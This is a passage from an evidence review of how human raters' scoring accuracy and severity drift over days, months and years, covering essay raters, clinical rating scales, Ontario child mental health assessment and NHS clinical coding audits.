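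The results also do not show that random checks are useless. Taplin and Reid's random-check group expected checks only after the work was over and received no feedback in the meantime. Testing programs that use validity responses as hidden checks can give raters results while they are still scoring, and can retrain or dismiss them. None of the student experiments tested hidden checks together with such feedback and consequences.

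Newer evidence on observers is scarce and mixed. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* (2025) found minimal variation in coding over nine months of data collection. It also cites a study of athletes' behavior in which coding had drifted after one week. Both concern consistency over time rather than the difference in reliability between announced and hidden checks.

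The size of that gap probably depends on the job, so programs would do better to measure their own than to borrow a figure from 1973. A program could randomly split a pool of pre-scored responses into two sets of similar difficulty, give one as an announced test, and mix the other unmarked into ordinary work the same week. If raters match 85% of consensus scores on the announced set and 78% on the hidden one, the program's announced recertification tests probably overstate everyday accuracy by about seven percentage points.

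## Retests after days, months and years

The student observers lost accuracy overnight, which is too fast for forgetting to explain much of the loss. To measure the effect of time, researchers have to test trained raters and retest them later. They have done this with essay raters after breaks of a few days, clinicians after several months or a year, and child mental health workers in Ontario after one and three years.

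### Days away from scoring

GRE raters have gaps between their scoring days, and ETS mixes validity responses into their work, so the program's ordinary records contain thousands of small retests. Finn and colleagues examined whether raters score less accurately after a break. Their model predicts the chance that a rater gives a response the correct score. In simplified form:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = baseline + a·G + b·D + c·T + r

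- P is the probability of a correct score.
- G is the number of days since the rater's last session.
- D is the number of consecutive days the rater has been scoring.
- T is the time the rater spends on the response.
- r is the rater's own level, which is higher for people who are generally more accurate.

In live scoring, raters were less accurate after longer breaks. *Simulations of Thought* (Moon, Finn and colleagues, 2018) reports that the number of consecutive scoring days made no difference.

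Each extra day off multiplies the odds of a correct score by the same factor, eᵃ. Suppose a is −0.02, a value invented for illustration. One day off would multiply the odds by 0.98, and two weeks off would multiply them by 0.76. For a rater with 70% accuracy, two weeks off would lower the odds from about 2.3 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1, or 64% accuracy.

But people don't usually forget at a constant rate. Moon and colleagues describe a curve on which most of the loss comes early, then tapers off. The table compares the constant daily effect with a hypothetical rater who loses at most six points, three of them in the first four days.

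| Days since last session | Accuracy with a constant daily effect | Accuracy with a loss that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 68% | 67% |
| 14 | 64% | 65% |
| 28 | 57% | 64% |

The two patterns are hard to tell apart in the first two weeks, but they call for different policies after that. If the loss levels off, a rater returning after four weeks needs about the same refresher as one returning after two.

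Finn, Arslan and Walsh (2020), in *Applying Cognitive Theory to the Human Essay Rating Process*, studied essays from the GRE and the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. After longer breaks, raters did worse on both the calibration sets they scored before a session and the validity responses they scored during it. The second result is more worrying because it suggests that the calibration sets did not fully refresh raters' memory.

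However, these breaks were not assigned at random. Someone who takes two weeks off may be ill, busy with another job or losing interest in the work, and any of these could lower accuracy even if the rater has forgotten nothing. The term for each rater's own accuracy level adjusts for people who are always less accurate, but not for a usually accurate rater who is having a bad month.

The results are compatible with Wendler and colleagues' finding that calibration lasts through at least three days of scoring. Raters who keep scoring get practice every day, and calibration seems to fade on days without practice. A program deciding who needs to recalibrate should therefore consider when each rater last scored, as well as when they last calibrated. A rater who calibrated ten days ago and has scored daily since then is probably better calibrated than one who calibrated five days ago and has not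 scored since.

Walsh, Arslan and Finn (2021), in *Computational Cognitive Modeling of Human Calibration and Validity Response Scoring*, used data from more than 23,000 GRE rating sessions to test the Predictive Performance Equation, a model in which skill grows with practice and declines with the time since that practice. The data supported the model. This result can be reconciled with the finding that consecutive scoring days made no difference, because a run of consecutive days is only a small part of an experienced rater's total practice, and someone near the top of the learning curve gains little from another day. Walsh and colleagues suggest that programs could use a model of this kind to set a separate training schedule for each rater.

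New raters have more room to improve than experienced ones. *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training* (2020) found that new essay raters became more accurate on average as they gained experience. If a program tests new raters in their first week and again months later, improvement from practice may therefore offset some of the drift.

### Months between ratings

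Retests after months come mostly from clinical research, where raters sometimes agree so little at the start that a retest can't show much loss of calibration. Cicchetti and Prusoff measured agreement on each item of the Hamilton Depression Scale before patients began treatment and again 16 weeks later. Thirteen of the 17 items had coefficients below 0.50 the first time, and 11 did the second time.

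In *Interrater reliability of motor severity scales for hemifacial spasm*, clinicians rated patients with a disorder that makes one side of the face twitch. The two rounds of rating were 138 to 184 days apart, and the clinicians had consensus training before the second. Agreement tended to rise, but not significantly on any single scale. Clinicians who had been harsher than their colleagues generally remained so, though by less. As with the leg examinations that Newble and colleagues studied, the training may have worked at first and its effect then faded, or it may never have worked well. Either way, the result supports the Council of Europe chapter's view that much of the difference in severity between raters remains after training.

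The largest retest in this range is the Hamilton scale study by Rothman and colleagues. Over 12 months, the group's ICC barely changed, but its match with expert ratings fell from 99.3% to 87%. The share of ratings that did not match the experts' therefore rose from 0.7% to 13%, so the abstract's description of the fall as slight is hard to justify.

The decline was concentrated in part of the group. Straight after training, individual raters' coefficients ranged from 0.695 to 0.976. A year later, the best raters were still in the good-to-excellent range, but more raters had fallen below 0.65, which is poor to fair by the abstract's classification. An average can hide this. If 150 of 167 raters stayed the same and the other 17 each lost 0.22, the average would fall by only 0.022, the same as the drop in the group's ICC. A program like this should retest everyone but would need to retrain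 only about one rater in ten.

Rothman and colleagues point out that when trial planners decide how many patients to recruit, they usually assume the ICC will stay the same throughout the trial. Random rating error makes a drug's effect harder to detect, and the number of patients needed is roughly proportional to 1/ICC. A trial that needs 300 patients at an ICC of 0.752 would need about 309 at 0.730, so the group's average decline makes little difference. At 0.65, it would need about 347. The raters who declined most are therefore a bigger problem for a trial than one would expect from the average, especially if several work at the same site.

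This evidence is weak despite the 167 raters. It comes from a conference abstract by ProPhase, which trains raters and so has a commercial interest in showing that they drift. The raters scored only two videotaped interviews each time, and the abstract does not report how often they used the scale in between. If the GRE results apply here, clinicians who rated patients every week should have drifted less than those who had not used the scale since training.

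An ICC for a scale's total score can also be high even when raters disagree about individual symptoms. Potts and colleagues obtained an overall ICC of 0.92 with a structured version of the Hamilton scale, yet two trained psychiatrists differed at least 20% of the time on items such as psychomotor agitation. If raters drift on only a few symptoms, the total score may hardly change.

Retesting raters with videos also doesn't test how well they interview. Kobak and colleagues certified their 46 raters partly by having them interview depressed patients while an assessor observed by teleconference. Repeating that assessment later in a trial would be a much better retest than another video. There is little published evidence on how long such skills last. *Are the effects of rater training sustainable?* (2007) addresses the question for a multicenter depression trial, but it is only a two-page letter.

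### Three years in Ontario

In 2000 the government of Ontario required about 120 children's mental health organizations to use the Child and Adolescent Functional Assessment Scale (CAFAS) to measure how well the children they treat are functioning. A practitioner scores a child's impairment in eight areas, such as school, home and self-harm, as 0 (minimal or none), 10 (mild), 20 (moderate) or 30 (severe). The total ranges from 0 to 240.

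*Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* (Barwick, Urajnik and Moore, 2012) followed two groups of practitioners who had qualified on the scale. Trainers from a Toronto hospital had taught 315 of them, and trainers inside their own organizations had taught the other 140. Both groups attended a two-day workshop, discussed six practice cases and then scored ten written cases alone. To qualify, they could make no more than two errors on each scale compared with the consensus scores. One year and three years later, they received ten more cases by email.

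The table gives the average correlation between practitioners' scores and the consensus scores, for five of the eight scales and the total.

| | Hospital trainers: start | 1 year | 3 years | Internal trainers: start | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners tested | 315 | 315 | 193 | 140 | 71 | 32 |
| School | 0.956 | 0.971 | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.989 | 0.960 |
| Behavior toward others | 0.953 | 0.885 | 0.945 | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.947 |
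| Moods and emotions | 0.911 | 0.953 | 0.916 | 0.933 | 0.939 | 0.890 |
| Self-harm | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.977 | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.953 |
| Thinking problems | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.962 | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.980 |
| Total | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.984 |

The correlations stayed high, and the changes did not all go in the same direction. School improved, behavior dipped at one year and then recovered, and moods rose at one year and then fell back. Differences between the cases are a likelier explanation than practitioners forgetting how to score behavior and remembering two years later, because both groups dipped on behavior and rose on moods in the same year. If everyone received the same ten cases, that set may have been harder to score for behavior and easier for moods. To rule this out, a retest needs sets of equal difficulty, or different sets in random order.

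Self-harm looks more like real drift. It fell in both groups and was still below its starting level three years later, with the larger drop among practitioners trained by colleagues. That drop is based on only 32 people, and Barwick and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results may be due to chance because they ran so many tests. They offer three possible explanations for the declines. Practitioners may see few children who harm themselves or have disordered thinking, and so get little practice at scoring them, which would fit the GRE results. Practitioners who often see severely ill children may start to underrate milder problems. Practitioners' characteristics, such as education or gender, may also have influenced the results.

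### Why a correlation misses a change in severity

A rater who starts to underrate milder problems has changed in severity, and a correlation may not detect that change. In March, the two essay raters who had each become a point too generous matched none of the consensus scores, yet their scores still had a correlation of 1.00 with the consensus. The correlation would also be 1.00 for a practitioner who matched every consensus score in the first year and scored every case 10 points too high three years later.

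The formula for the correlation shows why:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a case's consensus score, y is the practitioner's score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Adding 10 to every y also adds 10 to ȳ, so y − ȳ does not change and neither does r.

An error like this matters in Ontario because organizations compare a child's scores at the start and end of treatment. If a practitioner began scoring all eight scales 10 points lower between those two dates, a child who had not changed could appear to improve by up to 80 points.

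Correlations can also stay high when errors are scattered. Suppose the ten cases cover the whole scale, with three at 0, two at 10, two at 20 and three at 30. A practitioner who scores two cases one level too high or too low would have a correlation of about 0.93 or 0.94. With three such errors it would still be about 0.9, although three errors in ten would fail Ontario's qualifying test. The dip to 0.885 on the behavior scale might therefore reflect more errors than it seems to. The standard deviation between practitioners on that scale also rose that year from 0.06 to 0.17, so some probably did much worse than the average.

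Barwick and colleagues could have used their raw scores to calculate the average difference from the consensus score, which would have shown whether practitioners had become harsher or more lenient. Any program that retests its raters can calculate both that difference and exact agreement from the same scores.

### Who takes the retest, and how

Drift can also go unnoticed when people drop out of a study. After three years, 61% of the practitioners with hospital trainers and 23% of those with internal trainers were still in the study. Suppose that those who stayed match 90% of consensus scores and those who left would match only 75%. The true average would then be 84% in the first group and 78% in the second, but the retest would show 90% for both. It is also possible that those who left were just as accurate as those who stayed. Many may have changed jobs, in which case any drift no longer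 affects the province's data, though it still matters for estimating how long calibration lasts.

Some selection may have happened even earlier. All 315 practitioners in the first group completed the one-year retest, compared with 61% of the 1,889 qualified practitioners outside the study. This difference could hardly be due to chance. Either the sample included only people who had already returned their one-year cases, or the hospital followed up with these 315 much more persistently than with everyone else.

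The retests were also announced, so practitioners could presumably take their time, perhaps with the scoring manual open. The hidden checks on student observers suggest that accuracy in everyday work may be lower, though by an unknown amount. An announced retest mainly shows whether raters can still apply the rubric when they try. This helps in deciding whether to retrain them, because retraining will not help someone who knows the rules but no longer follows them.

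Written cases are also easier to rate than real ones, because the writer has already picked out the relevant facts. With a real child, the practitioner has to get those facts from parents, teachers and the child, who may not want to talk. Barwick and colleagues cite a study by Ogles and colleagues in which reliability was 0.90 for written cases and 0.66 for data from actual cases. A retest on written cases can't detect drift in how practitioners gather information.

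Finally, retesting gives raters practice. The province required regular booster exercises, so the three-year results don't show what happens to someone who qualifies and then goes three years without a check. At most, they show what happens two years after the previous retest. To measure longer intervals, a program would have to assign some raters at random to skip the one-year retest and then compare everyone at three years.

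Barwick and colleagues concluded that the results gave some support to retesting every three years instead of annually, and the hospital chose every two years. That may be a sensible compromise, since scoring retests and helping people who fail them takes staff time. But the study shows only that practitioners who stayed and took a retest along the way could still put written cases in roughly the right order. It is much weaker evidence that their scores for real children meant the same thing as before.

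### How rarely depression trials reported drift

Clinical trials could fill some of these gaps because they follow working raters for years and often record their interviews, but for a long time few of them published anything on the subject. Only three of the 63 eligible reports of depression trials published in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* and the *Archives of General Psychiatry* from 1996 to 2000 mentioned any check for rater drift. Twelve reported how well raters agreed, 11 stated the number of raters and six described the raters' training.

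Twelve of the reports stated how long the trial had recruited patients, typically three years or more, and none of those 12 mentioned a check for drift. Some teams may have checked without reporting it, but a reader could not tell which.

The omission can make a disappointing trial impossible to interpret. Small and colleagues tested the antidepressant fluoxetine in 671 older patients at 29 sites, with one training session before the trial and no measure of agreement between raters. Effect sizes at individual sites ranged from 1.84 in favor of the drug to 0.91 in favor of the placebo, and overall the drug did not significantly outperform the placebo. Without reliability data, we can't tell whether raters at different sites disagreed from the beginning, drifted apart later, or had nothing to do with the variation.

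It is unclear whether reporting has improved. *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* (2019) still cited the count of 63 reports as evidence that trials rarely publish the reliability of their ratings, so a newer count may not have been available. The paper also describes a promising method, used in five depression trials between 2009 and 2017, in which independent raters scored the same patients from recordings of the site raters' interviews. A team could watch for drift in real ratings without a separate test by plotting the difference between the two sets of scores each month, as long as it also checked the independent raters against a fixed standard.

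Some newer protocols plan for drift. *A randomized controlled trial to compare the effects of time-restricted eating*, a study of diet in people with bipolar disorder, calls for monthly reliability reviews of randomly selected recordings and retraining for assessors who have drifted. The trial of trauma-focused therapy for psychosis, which repeats its checks every four to six months, also plans to publish the agreement between raters on at least 60 interviews that two people scored, drawn from the whole length of the trial. A single figure for all of these interviews would average out any drift, so the trial should also report agreement separately for early and late interviews.

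## Long-run records of working raters

A retest shows how well raters can apply a rubric to test cases. Scoring programs also have records of raters' everyday work, some covering more than ten years. A rater who is steady for a week may still change over several months, so the findings depend on how long the record is.

### Hours, days and weeks

Examiners' scoring can change during a single exam. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (2022) studied clinical exams in which examiners scored some videotaped performances. Examiners gave the same videos 1.3 points (6.2%) less late in the sequence than early on, a small effect of about a third of a standard deviation. But the exams' scores as a whole showed no significant linear trend. Ordinary scores also depend on which students happen to come early or late, which can hide a change that shows up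 when examiners score the same performance at different times.

In 1990, Lunz and Stahl tracked rater severity across half-day sessions of a clinical exam, an essay exam and an oral exam. According to Baird and colleagues' summary, the clinical raters were severe in the second session and the essay raters in the third. Both groups then became more lenient, but the change was significant only in the clinical exam. Severity in the oral exam did not change significantly over time.

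Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed raters for about a week as they scored the writing of 8,285 elementary school students. According to Baird and colleagues, nine of the ten raters became more severe and one became more lenient. If each rater had been equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, the chance of nine or more moving in the same direction would have been only about 2%. However, *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) gives the number of raters as 16, so the nine-to-one split may leave some of them out. Park also reports that the same rater's severity differed significantly between days. Congdon and McQueen's findings suggest that programs should re-estimate severity for each scoring occasion.

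Pinot de Moira and colleagues (2002) found a shift in the same direction in a larger group over a longer period. Their 78 raters scored students' extended writing in English for several weeks and were significantly more severe at the end than at the beginning, though the effect was small. Baird and colleagues found no change during the marking of their geography and psychology papers.

These records do not support a general rule that raters become harsher as they tire or more lenient as they get used to the work. A program would have to measure the direction of drift in its own data before correcting for it.

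Group averages are also a poor guide to individual raters. Myford and Wolfe's *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* used data from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high school students take for college credit. Some raters became more or less accurate as scoring went on, and others changed how they used the scale's categories. Baird and colleagues report that the analysis covered 101 raters and 28 check essays, and that only a small proportion of raters changed significantly in severity, some becoming harsher and others more lenient.

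Unstable raters in that study were usually unstable on a single check rather than showing a trend. Chance could explain some of these cases, since a test at the usual 5% level would wrongly flag about five of 101 perfectly stable raters.

### Movement toward the average

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tried to reduce drift during scoring. They estimated each rater's severity in five successive scoring periods of the Golden State Examination, a test for high school students. They gave the results to table leaders, who interpreted them and reported to the raters. Over the five periods, raters drifted toward the group's average severity.

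The apparent benefit of feedback is uncertain because the planned comparison with a control condition failed. Hoskens and Wilson believed that the table leaders had contaminated it. A leader who learns from the feedback what severe scoring looks like could easily use that knowledge with raters who are supposed to receive none. The raters may therefore have converged because of the feedback, because they were working together, or because they had more practice.

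Some apparent movement toward the average can also be due to chance. Raters selected for extreme first results will probably look less extreme the next time, even if they have not changed. But chance does not make the whole group's estimates less spread out, so a program should check whether the standard deviation of all raters' severities falls from one period to the next. Even if raters do converge, they may converge on the wrong standard, which validity responses would reveal.

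In an earlier study, Wilson and Case (2000) gave raters feedback on their severity by half-day intervals over two scoring occasions. Park reports that the feedback helped some raters more than others, and that severity still drifted significantly between periods. Lumley and McNamara (1995) followed raters of an English test for health professionals on three occasions, the first two of which included training, and found that differences in severity persisted. Training and feedback may well reduce drift, but none of these studies gives a program grounds to stop measuring it.

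### More than 600,000 hidden checks

Results from small groups and short periods depend heavily on chance, so the largest recent record is especially useful. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) analyzed the scoring of an American test of English language arts in spring 2017. The 1,329 raters scored short written answers from 0 to 2, and 5% of the responses they saw were unmarked validity responses. They gave the validity responses 644,670 scores in total, about 485 per rater.

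Palermo measured how far each score was from the expert score, in either direction. The average difference was about 0.16 points, equivalent to roughly 16 one-point errors in 100 responses. It changed by less than 0.001 points per day after a rater started on an item. The raters as a group became neither more nor less accurate, but individual raters' accuracy varied considerably from day to day.

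The table shows where the variation in accuracy came from.

| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Scoring team | 0.7% |
| Test item | 2.9% |
| Rater | 2.9% |
| Individual response | 22.1% |
| Everything else | 71.4% |

Who scores an answer matters, even though the 2.9% is small. A rater one standard deviation less accurate than average would make about 22 or 23 one-point errors in 100 responses, compared with 16 for an average rater. The last row also includes raters' inconsistency and the difficulties individual raters had with particular responses, which the analysis could not separate from other causes.

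The responses had a much larger effect than lasting differences between raters, so a rater who seems to have a bad day may just have received harder validity responses. Before acting on one day's results, a supervisor should check how other raters did on the same responses.

Palermo's measure also doesn't distinguish scores that are too low from scores that are too high. If a rater scores 16% of responses a point too low in the first week and 16% a point too high in the fourth, the average error is the same in both weeks, although the rater has gone from harsh to lenient. The study is good evidence that the group's accuracy was stable, but it does not rule out changes in severity.

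Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, studied severity in England's national curriculum tests. They too found no overall trend but large variation within individual raters. Novices, experienced raters and team leaders were similarly accurate overall, and their accuracy changed in similar ways over time. Palermo points out that these raters knew they were being monitored, which may have made them more careful than usual. Experience also made no difference to accuracy in Palermo's own study, where the checks were hidden.

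ETS asks programs to investigate whether qualifying tests predict how accurately raters score afterward. In this study they did, but weakly. Raters whose agreement on the qualifying sets was ten percentage points higher had an average error that was smaller by less than 0.01 points. Raters who had confused a 0 with a 2 on one qualifying set but passed another made about two more errors per 100 responses than similar raters who had not made that mistake. As usual, the study had no later scores from people who failed to qualify.

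Evening-shift raters made about one more error per 100 responses than day-shift raters. Tiredness at the end of the day is one possible reason, but raters could choose their shift, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### From one year to the next

A scoring period of a few weeks may be too short for slow drift to appear. McKinley and Boulet (2004) studied a clinical skills exam for three months and adjusted for examinees' ability. Park reports that some raters who had seemed stable drifted significantly.

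Slow drift can be very small across a whole testing program. In *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program*, Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019) compared scores on validity responses in three successive administrations of a multi-state American test, from 2016 to 2018. Mathematics scoring was relatively stable. Short-answer scoring in English language arts became slightly more severe. Essay scoring became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others.

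Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) estimates that the cumulative effect of these changes on students' final scores was less than one point, on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points. That is less than 0.25% of the range on even the shortest scale.

This is strong evidence that drift did little harm to the program's averages, but weaker evidence that scoring was stable, because greater severity on one essay trait can cancel out greater leniency on another. That cancellation would not help a school that used the separate trait scores to plan its teaching. The comparison also assumes that the experts who scored the validity responses kept the same standard. All three researchers worked for Measurement Incorporated, a test-scoring company, which has an interest in showing that scoring is stable.

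Individual raters were much less predictable than the average. Baird and colleagues compared British examiners' severity across three years of exams. In psychology, an examiner's severity in one year did not correlate significantly with their severity in another, while in geography the correlation was moderate.

However, low correlations do not prove that examiners changed. Even two checks on the same examiners, seeded responses and supervisors' re-marking, were only moderately correlated. If half the variation in each year's severity estimates is noise, the estimates will correlate at only about 0.5 from year to year, even when nobody's true severity has changed. Baird and colleagues also note that high correlations should not be expected when examiners differ little from one another.

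*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers a longer period, from 2002 to 2014. It measured the severity and consistency of a large group of raters who scored the writing paper of a national exam in English as a foreign language. Individual raters were not stable on these measures, so it was difficult, though not impossible, to predict how they would score at the next administration. The group became more stable when its members stayed. Predictions were harder in years with low retention and many newcomers, which the study calls "cultural shocks."

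If that is right, losing half the raters in one year may do more damage than losing the same number gradually. Newcomers then have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from, and fewer raters have past scores that can link one year to the next. A program with high turnover should rely less on old severity estimates and check the current year's work more often. In medical licensing, Harik and colleagues also found that severity corrections sometimes became counterproductive within months.

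Data from Finland are better suited to separating the effects of experience and absence. In *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou studied 104 raters of a Finnish speaking test with 59,899 examinees, over 45 rating sessions from 2009 to 2019. Raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, and some types of experience had a larger effect than others. Raters who skipped sessions were more likely to be inconsistent.

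Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou regard a skipped session as a break from the community of raters. Forgetting would produce the same result, and GRE raters were also less accurate after longer breaks. The remedy depends on the explanation. A rater who has forgotten the rubric can practice alone with anchor examples, while one who has missed a year of decisions about difficult cases needs to find out what colleagues decided. Raters who skip sessions may also differ in other ways from those who attend, as may GRE raters who take longer breaks from those who take shorter ones.

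Long membership of a group does not guarantee agreement, though. Skar and Jølle studied part of Norway's national panel of writing raters. The first estimates, in autumn 2010, had shown large variation, but the organizers believed that years of training would slowly produce a shared way of reading the criteria. Skar and Jølle still found large variation in the raters' scores, in their interviews and in what they did as they scored. The raters may have disagreed even more without the training, but it had clearly not been enough to produce a shared reading of the criteria.

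### Large drift in the first days

The clearest contrast with the large essay-scoring programs comes from classroom observation. In *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (2015), Casabianca and colleagues analyzed nearly two years of lesson ratings. Drift was very large in raters' first days and continued throughout the study. The raters also grew further apart in severity.

One possible reason for the early change is that training material differs from ordinary work. Trainers choose examples that illustrate every point of the scale, so new raters may see as many excellent and terrible lessons as average ones. If most real lessons are fairly similar, raters may start to exaggerate small differences between them, or to judge each lesson against others they have seen instead of against the rubric. Each rater sees different lessons, so this could also make raters disagree more.

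Raters also have more to disagree about when observing a classroom than when scoring a short answer from 0 to 2, since two careful people may notice different things in the same lesson. The classroom study is therefore a poor guide to how much essay raters will drift, but it may be a better guide for other work that requires broad judgments about long and varied material.

Analyses of the essay-scoring records may also have missed some early drift. Palermo fitted a straight line to each rater's accuracy over time. Suppose a rater's average error is 0.18 for the first three days and 0.16 for the next 22. The fitted line would fall by only about 0.0005 points a day, which would be easy to overlook. Palermo also restarted the count of days whenever a rater moved to a new item, so "day one" was not always a rater's first day on the job. A program looking for early drift should plot the first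 few days separately.

Early drift affects only a small part of a rater's work if the rater stays for months. But if a program hires most of its raters at once, it affects all the work from the first days. The order of the work then matters, because if observers visit one group of schools in the first week and another group a month later, a change in their severity will look like a difference in teaching.

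A random order would spread the early ratings across both groups. It would not make them more accurate, so the program could also have someone rescore a new rater's first few days of work once the rater's scoring has stabilized. Another calibration session at the end of the first week also seems sensible, although none of these records shows how well it would work.

### How averages stay stable while raters move

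The simplest explanation for a stable average is that raters change in opposite directions and the changes cancel out. This seems to have happened to some extent on the Advanced Placement exam, where some raters became harsher and others more lenient. Uto (2022) cites several studies in which some raters stayed stable while others changed gradually, which would also leave the average nearly unchanged.

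Turnover can hide drift even when every rater moves in the same direction. Suppose a program has ten raters, and after each session the longest-serving one leaves and a new one joins. Newcomers start at the correct standard, and each rater then becomes 0.05 points more lenient per session. In any session, the newest rater is at the correct standard, the longest-serving is 0.45 points too lenient, and the average is 0.225 points too lenient. That average stays the same from session to session, although every rater who stays becomes more lenient.

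If this program stopped hiring and all its raters stayed, the average would immediately begin to rise by 0.05 points per session. Someone looking only at the averages might attribute the rise to something else that changed that year, such as a new rubric. Following the same raters from session to session would show that they were becoming more lenient. The example is plausible because the Finnish study also found that leniency grew with experience, though only slightly.

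How much changes in an individual rater's severity matter depends on what the scores are for. Suppose the group's average standard stays constant, but each rater's daily severity varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, independently of other raters. The table shows the typical error this causes in different results.

| Result | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One essay, one rater | 0.30 points |
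| One essay, average of two raters | 0.21 points |
| Average of 30 essays, all scored by one rater on one day | 0.30 points |
| Average of 30 essays, each scored by a different rater | 0.05 points |
| State average, 1,000 raters with equal shares of the essays | 0.01 points |

A state that reports only its overall average can safely ignore this kind of movement, but it matters to a student whose admission to a course depends on one essay. The third and fourth rows show that how essays are assigned to raters matters as much as the number of essays, since a teacher who gets back 30 scores from one harsh rater can't tell that the rater lowered the whole class's scores. Spreading each class's essays across many raters takes almost no extra work when scoring is done online.

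Changes in individual raters' severity also matter when a program uses past results to make decisions about raters. If severity is hard to predict from one year to the next, last year's harshest rater may be about average this year. Dismissing that person would be unfair and might not improve the scores. It makes more sense to base these decisions on a pattern across several periods, or on accuracy in the current one.

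Park simulated rater drift to test how well a statistical model could still place essays in the correct score category. Changes in severity had very little effect on the model's accuracy. Changes in discrimination, meaning how well a rater distinguishes between essays of different quality, had a greater effect.

This makes sense because a model can correct for a rater who has become harsher, but not for one whose scores have become nearly random. Despite Park's result, severity drift can still harm programs that report raw scores, because those scores aren't corrected for the rater. Most programs that plot their raters' average scores every week would notice a change in severity long before a loss of discrimination, because a rater who gives everything a 3 can have a normal average.

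### Drift in monitored programs

Nearly all these raters worked for programs that checked them and often acted on the results. According to Center for Assessment, when raters do poorly on pre-scored responses, programs usually retrain them, rescore their work or dismiss them. In the test that Palermo studied, supervisors also used the results to decide whose work to audit, and gave those raters feedback.

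The records therefore show how much drift remains after a program has tried to control it. Suppose 100 raters each start at 80% accuracy. In the second week, ten of them fall to 60%, and the program dismisses them at the end of that week. The group's accuracy drops to 78% in the second week and returns to 80% in the third. An analyst who saw only the first and third weeks would conclude that no drift had occurred. If the ten had stayed, accuracy would have remained at 78%, or fallen further if others had also declined.

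A program with a flat record has reason to be cautious about cutting back its checks to save money, because the checks may be keeping the record flat. The student observers lost accuracy when they thought nobody was checking. A flat record also does not prove that the monitoring works, since the raters may have been stable anyway. The classroom study shows that calibrating raters does not always keep them in agreement.

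Programs could learn more from the records they already have if they kept the scores of raters they dismiss, reported results separately for raters who stayed throughout, and noted the date of every warning and retraining session. An improvement just after a warning is still weak evidence that the warning worked, because programs usually warn raters after unusually bad results, which tend to be followed by better ones anyway.

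Random assignment would solve that problem. A program could give immediate feedback to a random half of the raters who fall below its threshold, give the other half the same feedback a week later, and compare the two groups during that week. To protect test takers, other raters could rescore everything the delayed group scored before the program reports any results. The two groups would need different supervisors, or the comparison could fail in the same way as Hoskens and Wilson's.

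## Audits of medical coding and content moderation

Scoring programs usually record who gave each score, so they can follow one rater from session to session. Audits of hospital coding typically sample a whole hospital's work instead. Such an audit estimates how many codes were wrong in one period, but on its own it cannot show whether the coders have changed how they code.

### From patient record to code

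Suppose a patient spends a week in an English hospital after a stroke. The doctors write "stroke" in the notes, a scan shows bleeding in the brain, and someone who has seen the blood results writes "low K" (low potassium). After discharge, a coder reads the record and picks a primary diagnosis, which is the main condition treated, then lists secondary diagnoses, such as diabetes, and any procedures. The coder uses ICD-10 codes for diagnoses and codes from OPCS-4, a British classification, for procedures. Software uses all the codes to assign the stay to a payment group.

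Medical coders have to rely on what doctors wrote. Radhakrishnan, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted education for clinicians and clinical coding staff*, taught junior doctors that coders cannot interpret clinical findings, so a doctor should write "hypokalaemia" instead of "low K." If no doctor connects a stroke patient's scan to the diagnosis, the coder may have to code the stroke as unspecified. RDaSH, an NHS trust in northern England, tells coders in its *Clinical coding for inpatient and community services policy* to contact the clinician when any part of the record is unclear.

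NHS England's *Annex* on coder training requires an initial course of at least 21 days for coders in general hospitals and a refresher every three years. The Ontario study tentatively supported the same interval for retesting, but its practitioners were learning eight short scales, not thousands of codes.

### How an auditor recodes a sample

Digital Health and Care Wales' *Clinical Coding Audit Methodology* describes how the agency audits hospitals' clinical coding. The agency draws a random list of episodes (periods of care under one consultant) from the national database. The hospital supplies the case notes, and auditors check the coder's work against the national standards. They look for wrong codes, missing codes and codes in the wrong order, and calculate the percentage correct.

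Some of the Welsh audit's rules probably make accuracy look better than it is. It covers only episodes of ten days or less, which excludes many complicated cases. Auditors also don't count extra codes as errors, because deciding whether a condition is relevant takes some discretion. They report these codes separately, but a coder who gradually added more marginal diagnoses would show no fall in accuracy.

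NHS England's *Data Security Standard 1* (2023) requires general hospitals to audit at least 200 episodes a year, or 2% of the total if that is fewer. To meet the standard, a hospital needs 90% accuracy for primary diagnoses and procedures and 80% for secondary ones. Mental health trusts need to audit only 50 episodes, and their thresholds are five percentage points lower.

A sample of 200 episodes is large enough to identify a badly coded hospital but too small to detect slow drift. If 90% of a hospital's primary diagnoses are correct, the standard error of the audit result is about 2.1 percentage points. A hospital with a true accuracy of 88% would reach the 90% threshold about 23% of the time, and one with 92% would miss it about 12% of the time. A fall from 93% one year to 90% the next would be about one standard error of the difference between the two audits. Results for individual coders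 are even less precise. If ten coders shared the 200 episodes equally, each coder's result would have a standard error of nearly seven points.

A hospital's audit score also depends on people other than the coders. NHS England asks auditors to separate coder errors from errors caused by other things, such as poor documentation, but counts both as inaccuracies in the overall score. The score could therefore fall because a new group of junior doctors writes worse notes. In a study led by Tsopra, coders who had only the discharge summary produced the wrong payment group in 42% of cases, compared with 31% when coding from the full case notes.

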